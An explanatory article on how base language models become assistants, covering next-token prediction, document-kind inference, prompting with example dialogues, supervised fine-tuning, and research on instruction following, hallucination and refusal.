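# From next-token prediction to assistant behaviour: instruction following, admitting uncertainty and respecting safety limits

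## Base models, assistants and the three behaviours compared

A language model is a computer program that estimates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. The first and largest part of their training consists of predicting text and doesn't involve users or requests. Developers then train the model further, on much less data, until it behaves as an assistant. The difference is clear in three behaviours: following instructions, admitting uncertainty and respecting safety limits. A model trained only to predict text shows each of them occasionally but not reliably.

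### Tokens, sampling and the training loss

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model in the example gives 44% to "all", 33% to "the", 15% to "your" and 8% to "that".

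To turn these numbers into text, a program draws one token at random in proportion to its probability, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. This is called sampling, and it is why the same question can get different answers. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. The program divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. In the textbook's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 44% to 59%, 0.1 raises it to 95%, and 100 makes the four words almost equally likely. Always taking the most likely token, called greedy decoding, removes the randomness but tends to produce generic, repetitive text.

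Pretraining, the stage that produces the model in the first place, runs over text that already exists, so the correct next token is always there to compare with. The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_{t+1}\mid w_1,\dots,w_t)$$

Here $w_1,\dots,w_t$ are the tokens so far, $w_{t+1}$ is the token that follows, $p$ is the probability the model gave to that token, and $T$ is the number of predictions. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the text. With natural logarithms, the loss in the example is about 0.82 if the text continues with "all" and about 2.53 if it continues with "that". The loss is zero for a token the model predicted with certainty. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its output, to lower the average loss.

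The pretraining loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to each actual next token, not on whether the text is true, helpful or safe. During pretraining the model predicts from the real preceding text, but during sampling it also builds on its own earlier output, including any mistakes.

A model at the end of pretraining, before anyone has trained it to act as an assistant, is a base model.

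### From base model to released assistant

The usual route from raw text to a product has five steps.

1. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text, much of it from the web.
2. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), also known as instruction tuning, the model goes on predicting tokens, now in example dialogues that pair requests with good responses.
3. In preference training, the model learns to give more probability to responses that people or other models judged better, and less to those they judged worse.
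4. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces whole responses of its own, and an algorithm adjusts it according to the score each response receives.
5. At release, the developer puts the model behind an interface, usually with a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that precedes whatever the user types.

Steps 2 to 4 together are post-training. These steps can overlap, since developers often use RL for preference training. Post-training can also be small compared with pretraining. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that post-training for InstructGPT, the instruction-following version of GPT-3, used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining.

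A released assistant still receives one long string of tokens and continues it. The string looks like a conversation because of the chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where the system, user and assistant turns begin and end. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a template in which one marker opens the user's turn, another opens the assistant's, and a special token closes the response. When a user sends a message, the software ends the string just after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model's continuation is the reply. The wording of the markers seems to matter little, since Hewitt and colleagues' conclusions held when they replaced the words "user" and "assistant" with the letters A and B.

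Strictly speaking, the assistant is a speaker in a dialogue, and the model writes that speaker's lines. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, stress this distinction because the same network can also write lines for the user or for characters in a novel. They also point out that a base model can serve as a rudimentary assistant if its input looks like a transcript. Amanda Askell and colleagues did this in 2021 by placing fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. This changes none of the model's parameters, and the transcript only makes a helpful reply the most probable continuation.

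### What each behaviour requires

Instruction following means consistently doing what the user asked, within any constraints the user stated, such as length, format, language or what to leave out. To be consistent, the model must still comply when the user rephrases the request, when the response is sampled again, or when the request comes late in a long conversation. For example, a model that keeps to a two-sentence limit in six tries out of ten has not learned to follow that limit.

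There is no natural line between following instructions and not following them, so Hewitt and colleagues compared base models with instruction-tuned versions of the same models. A language model judged which responses were better, with a correction for length. If the responses were equally good, the base model would win 50% of the time. The base version of Meta's Llama-2-7B won 2.4% of the time. The base version of OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately included instruction data in its pretraining text, won 4.7%.

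Admitting uncertainty means that what the model says matches what it knows, where a model loosely "knows" a fact if it reliably gives the right answer when asked. When it doesn't know, the honest reply may be "I don't know" or a vaguer answer that the model can support. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) contrasts "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as replies to a question about a date. A model can also claim ignorance too readily. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) reproduces two answers to the question of what malaria is, and the worse one is a plain statement of ignorance. As Kalai and colleagues note, a model that answered every question with "I don't know" would never state a falsehood. It would also be useless, so counting falsehoods is not enough to measure this behaviour.

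Respect for safety limits means declining harmful requests and staying within what the user or developer authorised, without refusing harmless requests. Authorisation matters once a model can act as well as write. A coding agent with permission to read a database but not change it respects the limit if it reports that a repair needs write access and stops, even though a workaround would finish the task. Without the condition about harmless requests, a model could meet the definition by refusing everything. Researchers therefore track two rates. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) reports how often a model withholds an answer when it should, and how often it does so when it should not.

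Instruction following and safety conflict when a user asks for something harmful. When OpenAI released InstructGPT, it acknowledged that training models to follow users' instructions may make them easier to misuse unless they also learn to refuse some requests.

### Three prompts

Three prompts illustrate the comparison. In the summary prompt, the user supplies a paragraph and asks for a two-sentence summary with nothing added. In the birthday prompt, which comes from Kalai and colleagues, the user asks for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist who is not widely known. The model should give only the day and month, and only if it knows them. In the harmful prompt, the user asks for a practical way to embezzle money from an employer.

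| Prompt | What a base model typically writes | What an assistant should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summary | More text of the same kind: another paragraph, a second exercise, or a summary that overruns the limit and keeps going | Write two sentences that are faithful to the paragraph, then stop |
| Birthday | A date in the right format, or more questions of the same sort | Give the date if it is known, and otherwise admit not knowing it |
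| Harmful request | The rest of whatever document the request seems to open, such as a forum thread with instructions, a crime story or a legal warning | Decline to supply the method, and help with legitimate needs nearby, such as how firms detect fraud |

The middle column describes tendencies. According to Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, a base model given a request may repeat it, invent further questions, add background, or answer in a way that people find incoherent or unhelpful. Jurafsky and Martin reprint two such early failures from OpenAI's GPT models. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model wrote "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." Asked to translate "The small dog" into French, it wrote that the small dog crossed the road. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) reports that InstructGPT answered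 the moon landing request by saying that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

Newer base models behave similarly. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) gives an example from Ministral-3-8B, which the French company Mistral released in December 2025. Given a request to list three causes of the First World War, the base version continued it as a page from a homework-help site, with user names, ID numbers and timestamps from 2013. The excerpt contains no causes. The temperature was 0.1, so random sampling is unlikely to explain the result.

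The programming notebook *Base Model vs. Instruction-Tuned Model* gives a fuller comparison. It runs both versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a question about what to do on a coming trip to Paris. The base version's output began as more dialogue from someone in the conversation, with requests for more detail about the travel plans and then for tips "other than walking around the city". It then switched speaker, with an apology that "as an AI language model" it had no information about the trip, followed by a numbered list that included booking flights early to avoid getting stuck in traffic. The limit of 150 tokens cut the output off. The instruct version's answer opened with "Great question!", suggested the Eiffel Tower, the Louvre, Notre-Dame and Le Marais, recommended Montmartre twice, and ended on its own after a wish that the traveller have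 fun.

The comparison is not a clean experiment, because the instruct version also had a chat template, a system prompt about helping travellers and an exchange of greetings before the question, while the base version had only the question. Some of the contrast must come from this framing, and the notebook prints only one sample from each version. Both versions gave travel advice, none of it brilliant, but the base version's output was inconsistent about who was speaking, to whom, and when the reply was over. Its apology is also a reminder that the training text of recent base models can include plenty of assistant dialogue. Hewitt and colleagues remark that developers now commonly mix instruction data into pretraining.

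Of the three prompts, the birthday prompt is the one a finished assistant is most likely to fail too. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues put it three times to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, through its public chat app. The replies were 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn. The three different answers are a clear sign that the model lacked this information, yet it gave a date each time, even though the prompt explicitly allowed it not to answer.

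### Abstention and refusal

A good assistant might begin its replies to the birthday prompt and the harmful prompt with the same words, "I can't". Abstention is declining to answer because the model does not know or cannot tell, while refusal is declining because the answer would do harm or because the model lacks permission to give it. We can tell them apart by giving the model the missing information. If the user pastes in a biography with the date of birth, the model should answer the birthday prompt, but it should still refuse the harmful prompt if the user pastes in a manual on embezzlement.

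Researchers use the terms "abstention" and "refusal" inconsistently. Itai and colleagues call every case abstention and distinguish three causes: an unclear question, missing knowledge and a conflict with human values. For example, the question of when the film *Casino Royale* came out is unclear because more than one film has that title. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) call every case refusal, either knowledge-based or safety-based. In their terms, the birthday prompt calls for a knowledge-based refusal.

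The confusion has some basis in the models themselves. Son and colleagues wrote 213 sets of matched prompts. In a typical pair, one prompt asks for the phone number of a person who does not exist, which the model cannot know, and the other asks for a real person's number, which it should withhold for privacy. Each prompt has a near-identical twin that the model can properly answer. The researchers compared each prompt with its twin by looking at the activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a prompt. The shift from answering to declining pointed in a similar direction for both kinds of prompt, with a peak cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 across six models (1 would mean the same direction, 0 unrelated ones).

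A classifier trained to detect safety-based refusals from the activations also detected knowledge-based ones with 80 to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on knowledge-based refusals detected safety-based ones with only 58 to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues conclude that the decision to decline forms first and the reason for it is settled in later layers. They kept only prompts on which all six models behaved as intended, so results for borderline cases may be less clear-cut.

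Itai and colleagues calculated the direction for each of their three causes of withheld answers from 64 pairs of prompts, such as a question about the author of an invented novel and the same question about *Pride and Prejudice*. They then added one direction at a time to the activations of Qwen3-4B, another small Alibaba model, while it was answering. Pushing the model towards withholding answers for one reason also changed how often it withheld them for the others. Training a model to refuse more could therefore plausibly make it say it doesn't know more often too, including about things it does know.

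## What predicting the next token rewards

The pretraining loss does not measure whether a text is true, helpful or safe, so it rewards a helpful answer only where the corpus contains one.

### The lowest possible loss

Take a single context, such as the first half of a sentence. Let $q(w)$ be the share of cases in which token $w$ follows it in the corpus, and $p(w)$ the probability the model gives to $w$. The average loss at this point splits into two terms:

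$$-\sum_w q(w)\log p(w)\;=\;-\sum_w q(w)\log q(w)\;+\;\sum_w q(w)\log\frac{q(w)}{p(w)}$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the text is. It does not depend on the model, so training cannot reduce it. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between text and model, which is zero when $p$ equals $q$ and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the distribution of the text.

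Suppose that 70% of the sentences about bats' eyesight in a corpus repeat the myth that bats are blind, and 30% correct it. A model that assigns 70% probability to the myth and 30% to the correction has a loss of 0.61, the entropy of that split. A model that assigns 10% to the myth and 90% to the correction has a loss of 1.64. The second model would serve readers better, but further pretraining on this corpus would undo the improvement.

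A forum post that misled or harmed thousands of people counts for as much as a careful encyclopedia article of the same length. The pseudonymous janus (2022), in *Simulators*, an essay on what kind of thing a text predictor is, says that training makes such a model realistic rather than correct, and realism includes predicting people faithfully when they are wrong. (Matching the frequencies of the corpus has a useful side too, since it is also why a base model's probabilities can be well calibrated.)

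A lower loss doesn't guarantee better scores on tests of ability. While developing the 80-billion-parameter base model described in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the Russian company Yandex ranked models by their loss on held-out documents from the training corpus, and again by their average benchmark score. The two rankings had an agreement score of only 42%. Agreement rose to 87% when Yandex used the same formula to measure the loss on selected web pages, and to 93% on benchmark data.

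### Guessing the kind of document

A bare question could open many kinds of document, and most of them don't continue with an answer. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, treat each document as the product of a hidden concept that the model has to infer from the text so far. If we take the concept to be the kind of document, $z$, then the probability of a continuation $y$ after a prompt $x$ is

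$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)$$

Here $p(z\mid x)$ is the probability that the prompt comes from a document of kind $z$, and $p(y\mid x,z)$ is the probability that the prompt is followed by $y$ in that kind of document. The formula gives the output of any model that matches the corpus, whether or not the model computes the sum explicitly.

The following numbers, which are invented, compare a bare question with the same question placed between "Q:" and "A:".

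| Kind of document | Chance that a direct answer follows | Weight for the bare question | Weight with "Q:" and "A:" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quiz list | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Forum thread | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Question-and-answer page | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

For the bare question, the chance of a direct answer is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.325. With the labels, it is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.83. The model has the same parameters and knowledge in both cases. By Bayes' rule, a shift this large requires the labels to be 45 times as common around such questions on question-and-answer pages as in quiz lists, and 27 times as common as in forum threads. That seems plausible, since question-and-answer pages use these labels all the time.

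The mixture accounts well for the four typical failures of base models that Lin and colleagues list. Extra questions are the normal continuation of a quiz or exam paper. Added context fits forum threads, where users often expand on their opening question before anyone replies. Repetition of the question fits pages that print it as both title and heading, or threads in which a reply quotes the original post. A poor answer can come from the right kind of document, because many answers on the web are careless, incomplete or rude, and the model assigns those a share of the probability.

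A bad continuation is hard to reverse because each sampled token becomes part of the prompt. Suppose a second question follows a bare question in 80% of quiz lists, 5% of forum threads and 2% of question-and-answer pages. If the model writes a second question, the weight of the quiz list rises from 0.5 to about 0.95, and a third question is nearly certain to follow.

Xie and colleagues studied how examples in a prompt determine which pattern a model continues. Given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", although ordinary biographies don't jump from one person's nationality to the next person's name. They proved, for simplified artificial documents, that the weight of every wrong concept shrinks towards zero as the number of examples grows, provided the concepts are different enough. The proof assumes that the model fits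 the corpus exactly, which real models don't. In their experiments, larger models continued the pattern more accurately than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, so the distribution of the corpus can't be the whole explanation.

Experiments on full-sized models provide further evidence. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave base models 500 maths questions and had another model judge whether each output answered the question or only continued the text. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when a template presented the question as part of a conversation between a user and an assistant.

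Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, went further and edited the training text. They used Olmo-3-7B, an open model with published training data. Its mid-training, a late part of pretraining on more carefully selected text, includes many synthetic reasoning traces, which are worked solutions written by other models. 83% of these traces begin with "Okay". The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token sample of this text and retrained the model from the same checkpoint. They then started each response to a set of maths problems with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Chicken". Accuracy was 2.4% with the original data and 37.2% with the edited data, about the same as when responses started with "Okay".

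In another version, they also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in short question-and-answer documents. Responses that began with "Okay" then posed a new question instead of solving the one given, and accuracy fell to 0.2%. The opening word seems to serve as evidence of what kind of text follows, regardless of what the word means.

### Authors and characters

To predict a document, it often helps most to infer who wrote it. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) tested this with an artificial encyclopedia. One third of its authors believe one set of statements, another third believe a different set, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article lists ten statements its author believes. Andreas trained a small network to predict 10,000 such articles, with no information about the authors.

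Of the articles the network then generated, 31% fitted the first type of author, 33% fitted the second, and 36% fitted only the third. A simple classifier given the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's initial state to the average for the first type, it produced articles of that type 89% of the time. The network as a whole has no consistent beliefs, because its articles contradict one another as the encyclopedia's do, but it can write consistently as a particular author.

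Something similar happens with real text. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews. A single unit in the network came to track whether the reviewer liked the product, and its value predicted with 92% accuracy whether the star rating was high or low. By fixing the unit at an extreme value, the researchers could make the network write praise or complaints.

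To predict the next token in fiction, a model has to represent several people at once. Marks and colleagues gave the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. In the model's continuation, David writes a lukewarm reference. Predicting this requires some representation of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

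*Simulators* generalises these observations by describing the network as a simulator and the authors and characters it writes as simulacra. The laws of physics govern both people and rocks without sharing the people's goals. Similarly, a text predictor can write characters with any goals and any level of competence up to its own. During pretraining the model never acts on its own output, so this stage does not train it to steer events towards a goal of its own. This argument does not automatically extend to reinforcement learning, which scores whole responses.

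On this view, a helpful and honest assistant is one of many characters a base model can write, and pretraining does not favour it over the others. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) offers some evidence for this from a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo series. Šekrst sampled continuations of prompts about machine consciousness at many points during pretraining. Chatbots and other AI systems appeared in the third person in 29% of the continuations. Only 765 continuations were written in the first person as an AI, and 74% of those came from prompts that asked for the continuation of a story about a chatbot. By the end of pretraining, there were about 6 continuations with a first-person AI for every 100 that mentioned one in the third person. After post-training, there were 195 for every 100.

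The authors a model infers can be quite rough. Andreas quotes an output whose narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, yet remembers her always making it for them in childhood. No coherent author would write that, and the output came from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions. The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues extends the simulator view to finished assistants.

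### Does "only predicting text" imply weak abilities?

One reply to the common objection that a system trained only to predict text can only imitate its surface is that the task is much harder than it sounds. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people make over 18,000 guesses at the next token in passages from the web. The participants were right 29% of the time, and GPT-3 56%. Even a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice didn't help much, since people who had made over 500 guesses still scored between 26% and 32%. Part of the gap reflects people's unfamiliarity with tokens, as it shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words.

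This result also shows that loss is a poor measure of usefulness. A 125-million-parameter model predicts web text better than people do, but it is much worse than they are at almost any task they would give an assistant.

Predicting some text requires the ability to do the work behind it. Marks and colleagues give the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a model can continue correctly only if it has learned some method of multiplication. A model's ability is also not strictly limited by that of the people who produced its training data. *Simulators* cites the Decision Transformer, a model that learned to predict sequences of actions. Although it was trained on random behaviour, it could produce action sequences far better than random when researchers asked for a good outcome.

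Recent base models' test scores make the simple form of the objection hard to defend. Yandex's model solved 88.7% of the olympiad-level maths problems in IMO-AnswerBench in at least one of eight attempts. On the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, it solved 96.7% in at least one of 32 attempts. These scores measure whether the model can solve a problem at all, which is a lower bar than solving it every time.

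Wang and colleagues found that Olmo-3-7B solved 42% of the problems in the MATH-500 benchmark in a single attempt. When they supplied the first two tokens of each response (a full stop with a blank line, then the word "Okay"), it solved 78%. A version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning solved 75%. In the researchers' own training runs, reinforcement learning raised the probability of this opening from 0.14 to 0.65 and changed the rest of the response comparatively little. The model already had much of the ability before reinforcement learning, but its usual opening did not lead to it. The result varies by model, and the researchers found no opening that worked for Llama-3.1-8B.

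*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) raises a more serious form of the objection, about planning. During pretraining the model predicts each token from the real text before it, so it always sees the correct early steps of a solution. The paper argues that this training itself causes some failures, beyond the small errors that accumulate during sampling. It also points out that a model can predict web text better than humans do and still plan poorly. However, it cites theoretical work showing that some multi-step tasks, otherwise unlearnable, become learnable when the training text spells out each step. Worked reasoning in the corpus therefore matters a great deal, and both Yandex's model and Olmo-3 had plenty of it. Their scores are better evidence of what prediction can achieve with well-chosen text than of what it achieves with ordinary web pages.

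### Assistant text in the training corpus

Some assistant text gets into pretraining by accident, because people post chatbot conversations online. Šekrst counted the phrase "as an AI language model" in several collections of training text. It does not occur in the Pile, a corpus of 383 billion tokens that predates the spread of chatbots. Dolma, a later corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens, has 0.28 occurrences per billion tokens, or roughly 730 in total. The dialogues used to fine-tune OLMo 2 have between 2,400 and 2,900 per billion. Searching for one stock phrase misses most assistant dialogue, so these counts are better for comparing the collections than for estimating how much assistant text they contain.

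Developers also add far larger quantities of such text on purpose. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, finds that instruction data and question-and-answer data are increasingly common in mid-training. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a mid-training corpus for a Japanese-English model, made up of instructions and responses covering general topics, maths, coding and reasoning. Because the synthetic examples were uneven in quality, the developers had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b rewrite them, aiming for clear, self-contained instructions and accurate, complete answers. The model therefore learns to predict something close to good assistant behaviour before post-training begins.

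Yandex's corpus combines natural text, augmented or corrected versions of existing text, and wholly synthetic problems with solutions. General pretraining used 17.5 trillion tokens. The last of the four pretraining stages added 280 billion tokens aimed at reasoning and tool use, but Yandex still calls the result a base model.

Developers add such material to pretraining data partly because models learn facts better when the facts appear in several forms. In a small trial, Yandex compared repeated training on the same encyclopedia pages with training on a mixture of the pages, rewritten versions and question-and-answer pairs. The mixture raised the score on a test of facts from 59.5% to 66.4%. Developers also want to prepare models for later training. Yandex found that including records of tool use in pretraining improved the results of later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

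Experimental projects have gone further. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes a method for turning web documents into pairs of instructions and answers, about three per document. The method produced about 300 billion tokens from one web corpus, and the researchers pretrained models with 1.8 billion parameters on such pairs instead of the original documents. The very small models in *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) learned only from chat dialogue, 1.5 billion tokens of it, so the ordinary next-token objective rewarded them for predicting the text of a chatbot conversation.

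Changing the document mixture can change the response to the same prompt without changing the objective. For example, if assistant dialogues are added to the invented corpus above, take half the weight for a bare question, and continue with a direct answer 95% of the time, the chance of a direct answer rises from 0.325 to about 0.64.

Models also learn the patterns in synthetic text. Yandex tried adding answers written by its search system to the training data, and these often gave a birth date when the question asked only for someone's age. A model trained on such pairs may treat the date as a required part of the answer, or give it instead of the age. Other answers responded to ambiguous questions by picking one meaning without saying so. After this training, a test model was asked in Russian how long crows incubate their eggs, and it gave the number of eggs. With one example question and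 answer in the prompt, it gave the breeding season, and with two, it gave the incubation time. Some developers now deliberately train models on synthetic text to teach them how an assistant should behave.

### What this does to comparisons

Comparing a base model with its assistant version shows the effect of post-training only if the base model hasn't already had similar training. Liu and colleagues found that it sometimes has. All the Qwen2.5 base models they tested, from Alibaba, answered every question even without a template, and the researchers warn that these models resemble fine-tuned ones. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, and they call it nearly pure. Alibaba had included question-and-answer pairs from a chat model in the pretraining data for Qwen2.5-Math. Liu and colleagues suspect that the pairs appeared there as plain running text, which would explain why the models answer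 a question given without a template.

The same study found that scores depend heavily on the prompt. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 69.0% of MATH-500 with no template, 61.6% with four worked examples in the prompt, and 50.6% with Qwen's own chat template. It solved none of the problems with the template that had helped Llama and DeepSeek. A researcher who started reinforcement learning with that last template could report an enormous improvement, even if much of the training had only repaired the damage from an unfamiliar format. Assistant text in pretraining can therefore make post-training look less important than it is when the base model receives a familiar prompt, and more important than it is when the prompt is unfamiliar.

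Comparisons between base models have the same problem. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base solved 80.7% of MATH-500 in Yandex's tests when the prompt included worked examples. On a harder set of maths and programming problems without examples, it scored close to zero in every setting Yandex tried. The harder problems explain some of the drop, but the missing examples probably explain much of it, because three other base models did well on the same set.

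Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing models with published training data, as Šekrst did with OLMo 2 and Pythia, and by trying several prompt formats on each base model. They can also choose base models whose developers did not deliberately add instruction data. For this reason, OLMo-7B's low win rate in Hewitt and colleagues' comparison is more informative than a similar figure for a Qwen model would be. For tasks that involve tools, Yandex gave every base model the same supervised fine-tuning before testing it. This makes the comparison fairer, but the test then measures how well each model responds to fine-tuning rather than what it does as a base model.

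## How a base model comes to follow instructions

A base model can follow many instructions without further training if the right text comes before the request. Comparing a base model prompted this way with one that has been trained further gives a rough idea of how much of the behaviour comes from pretraining.

### Prompting alone

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) placed fourteen conversations, about 4,600 words in total, before each request. Two of the researchers had written them without much planning, before they had any tests to tune them to. In every conversation the assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. A model's reply ended when it wrote "Human:", the label that opens the person's next turn.

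None of the conversations shows the assistant refusing anything. Even so, the prompt made the models better at choosing the less harmful of two replies, and they often avoided harmful behaviour in open conversation. We would expect this if the models infer a character from the conversations and then predict what that character would do in a new situation.

The prompt worked better on larger models. It lowered small models' scores on Python programming tests, presumably by confusing them, but raised the scores of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. A shorter prompt with only one conversation seemed to produce less helpful replies. The researchers didn't ask people to compare models with no prompt, because such models would rarely have kept to the dialogue format or stopped in the right place.

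Prompted models still made things up when people talked to them. Askell and colleagues also worried that a prompt might only get a model to imitate an honest expert, without making it honest about its own abilities. The model might, for example, imply that it can book a flight when it can't.

A long prompt also takes up space in every conversation. To avoid this, the researchers trained a copy of the model to predict without the prompt what the original predicts with it, a method they call context distillation. The loss is

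$$L(\theta)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X\mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is text from a large corpus, $p_0$ is the original model, $p_\theta$ is the copy, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their predictions. Distillation differs from training on the text of the prompt. A model prompted with the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next. Training on that list instead wouldn't make the model predict 64 at the start of a new text, although the model would quickly pick up the pattern once consecutive numbers appeared. People preferred the prompted model to the distilled one only about 53% of the time, so distillation lost little.

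Two years later, Lin and colleagues got good results from URIAL, a much shorter prompt of 1,011 tokens. It consists of a system prompt and three example requests with responses. The requests are about renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The responses follow the style of ChatGPT, with an engaging opening, a numbered list where it suits the question, and a short summary. In the response to the torture request, the assistant declines, comforts the user and suggests constructive alternatives.

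The researchers tested the prompt on 800 ordinary requests and 200 harmful ones. GPT-4 scored the responses to the ordinary requests from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored the responses to the harmful ones for safety. The table gives the average of the six scores.

| Base model | Simple template | URIAL | Developer's tuned version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
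| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With a few plainly written examples and no system prompt, Llama-2-7B scored 3.18, compared with 4.33 with URIAL. About a third of that gap comes from the safety score, which rose from 1.97 to 4.29. Five more examples, one of them about safety, raised the safety score to 4.97 but lowered all the other scores.

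The judges were OpenAI models and may have favoured URIAL because its example responses imitate the style of OpenAI models. People agreed with the GPT-based judgments in 87.8% of pairwise comparisons, so the large gains are probably real, but I would not read much into a difference like 4.74 against 4.67. Lin and colleagues say that training may still be necessary for programming, mathematics and interactive agents.

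### Supervised fine-tuning step by step

SFT makes the model behave this way without the examples in the prompt. The procedure is simple:

1. Developers collect requests with good responses. People write some of them, and others come from web forums or from existing assistants.
2. A program puts each pair into the chat template, with a special token at the end of the response.
3. The model predicts the tokens as in pretraining, but the program calculates the loss on the response only.
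4. Training lowers this loss, often passing over the same examples several times.

Restricting the loss to the response is called masking. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, write the masked loss for one example as

$$L=-\sum_{i}\delta_i\,\log p_\theta(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

where $t_i$ is the $i$-th token, and $\delta_i$ is 1 if that token belongs to the response and 0 otherwise. Suppose the summary prompt takes up 160 tokens and the two-sentence summary takes up 50. Only the 50 tokens of the summary and the token that ends it contribute to the loss. The model still reads the other 160, because it predicts the summary from them, but it gets no practice in writing requests. Masking is a common convention rather than a necessity. Hewitt and colleagues cite a study in which training on the request and the response together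 gave better results.

In Hewitt and colleagues' experience, base models tend to go on too long because the token that ends a response rarely becomes the most likely one early enough. SFT provides many examples of replies that stop when they have answered the question.

SFT has the same blind spot as pretraining. If a demonstration contains a confident error, the model learns to predict a confident error.

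### Which tokens change

Lin and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B token by token with its chat version, which had been through both SFT and reinforcement learning, to find out how much that training changes a model's output. The chat model answered 1,000 requests, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the same request and the response so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the chat model had chosen.

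The base model's first choice matched the tuned model's for 77.7% of the tokens, and 92.2% of the tuned model's choices were among the base model's top three. The two models mostly agreed on the words that carried information. In a response about the smallest dog breed, for example, the base model also ranked "Chihuahua" first. The tokens it ranked lower often shaped the reply, such as "Thank", "However", "Here" and "Remember", or introduced a refusal, such as "cannot" and "sorry". The differences were largest at the start of a response and shrank as it went on. Two other pairs of base and tuned models gave similar results.

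These percentages understate the change. In a 200-token response, 22.3% means the base model would have produced a different token in about 45 places. The comparison also gave the base model the chat model's text before each token, so the base model never had to continue from its own output. In ordinary use, a different token early on can lead to a different kind of document. The base model writes a fluent answer after "Thank you for asking! The", but it is unlikely to produce that opening itself.

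Calling the changed tokens stylistic can also mislead. A reply to the embezzlement request might begin with "I cannot" or "Here are", and those few common words determine whether the user gets the method. Hewitt and colleagues make a related point with chess. A weak program may play the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, yet working out which of the other 5% of moves to change, and how, could be very complicated.

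### Training without matching instructions

Hewitt and colleagues then tested how complicated the change is for instruction following. In their first experiment, they fine-tuned base models on about 1,000 good responses without the requests. Each example was an empty user turn followed by a response, such as a recipe or a travel plan, so the training contained no direct information about which response belongs to which request.

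Models trained on responses alone, without the requests, still followed instructions. In head-to-head comparisons with models trained on the same responses together with the requests, Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of the time and OLMo-7B won 43.7%. The base models had won less than 5%. The result for OLMo-7B hardly changed when the researchers removed most of the response openings that repeated the request, which suggests that the model did not depend on those openings to learn what had been asked.

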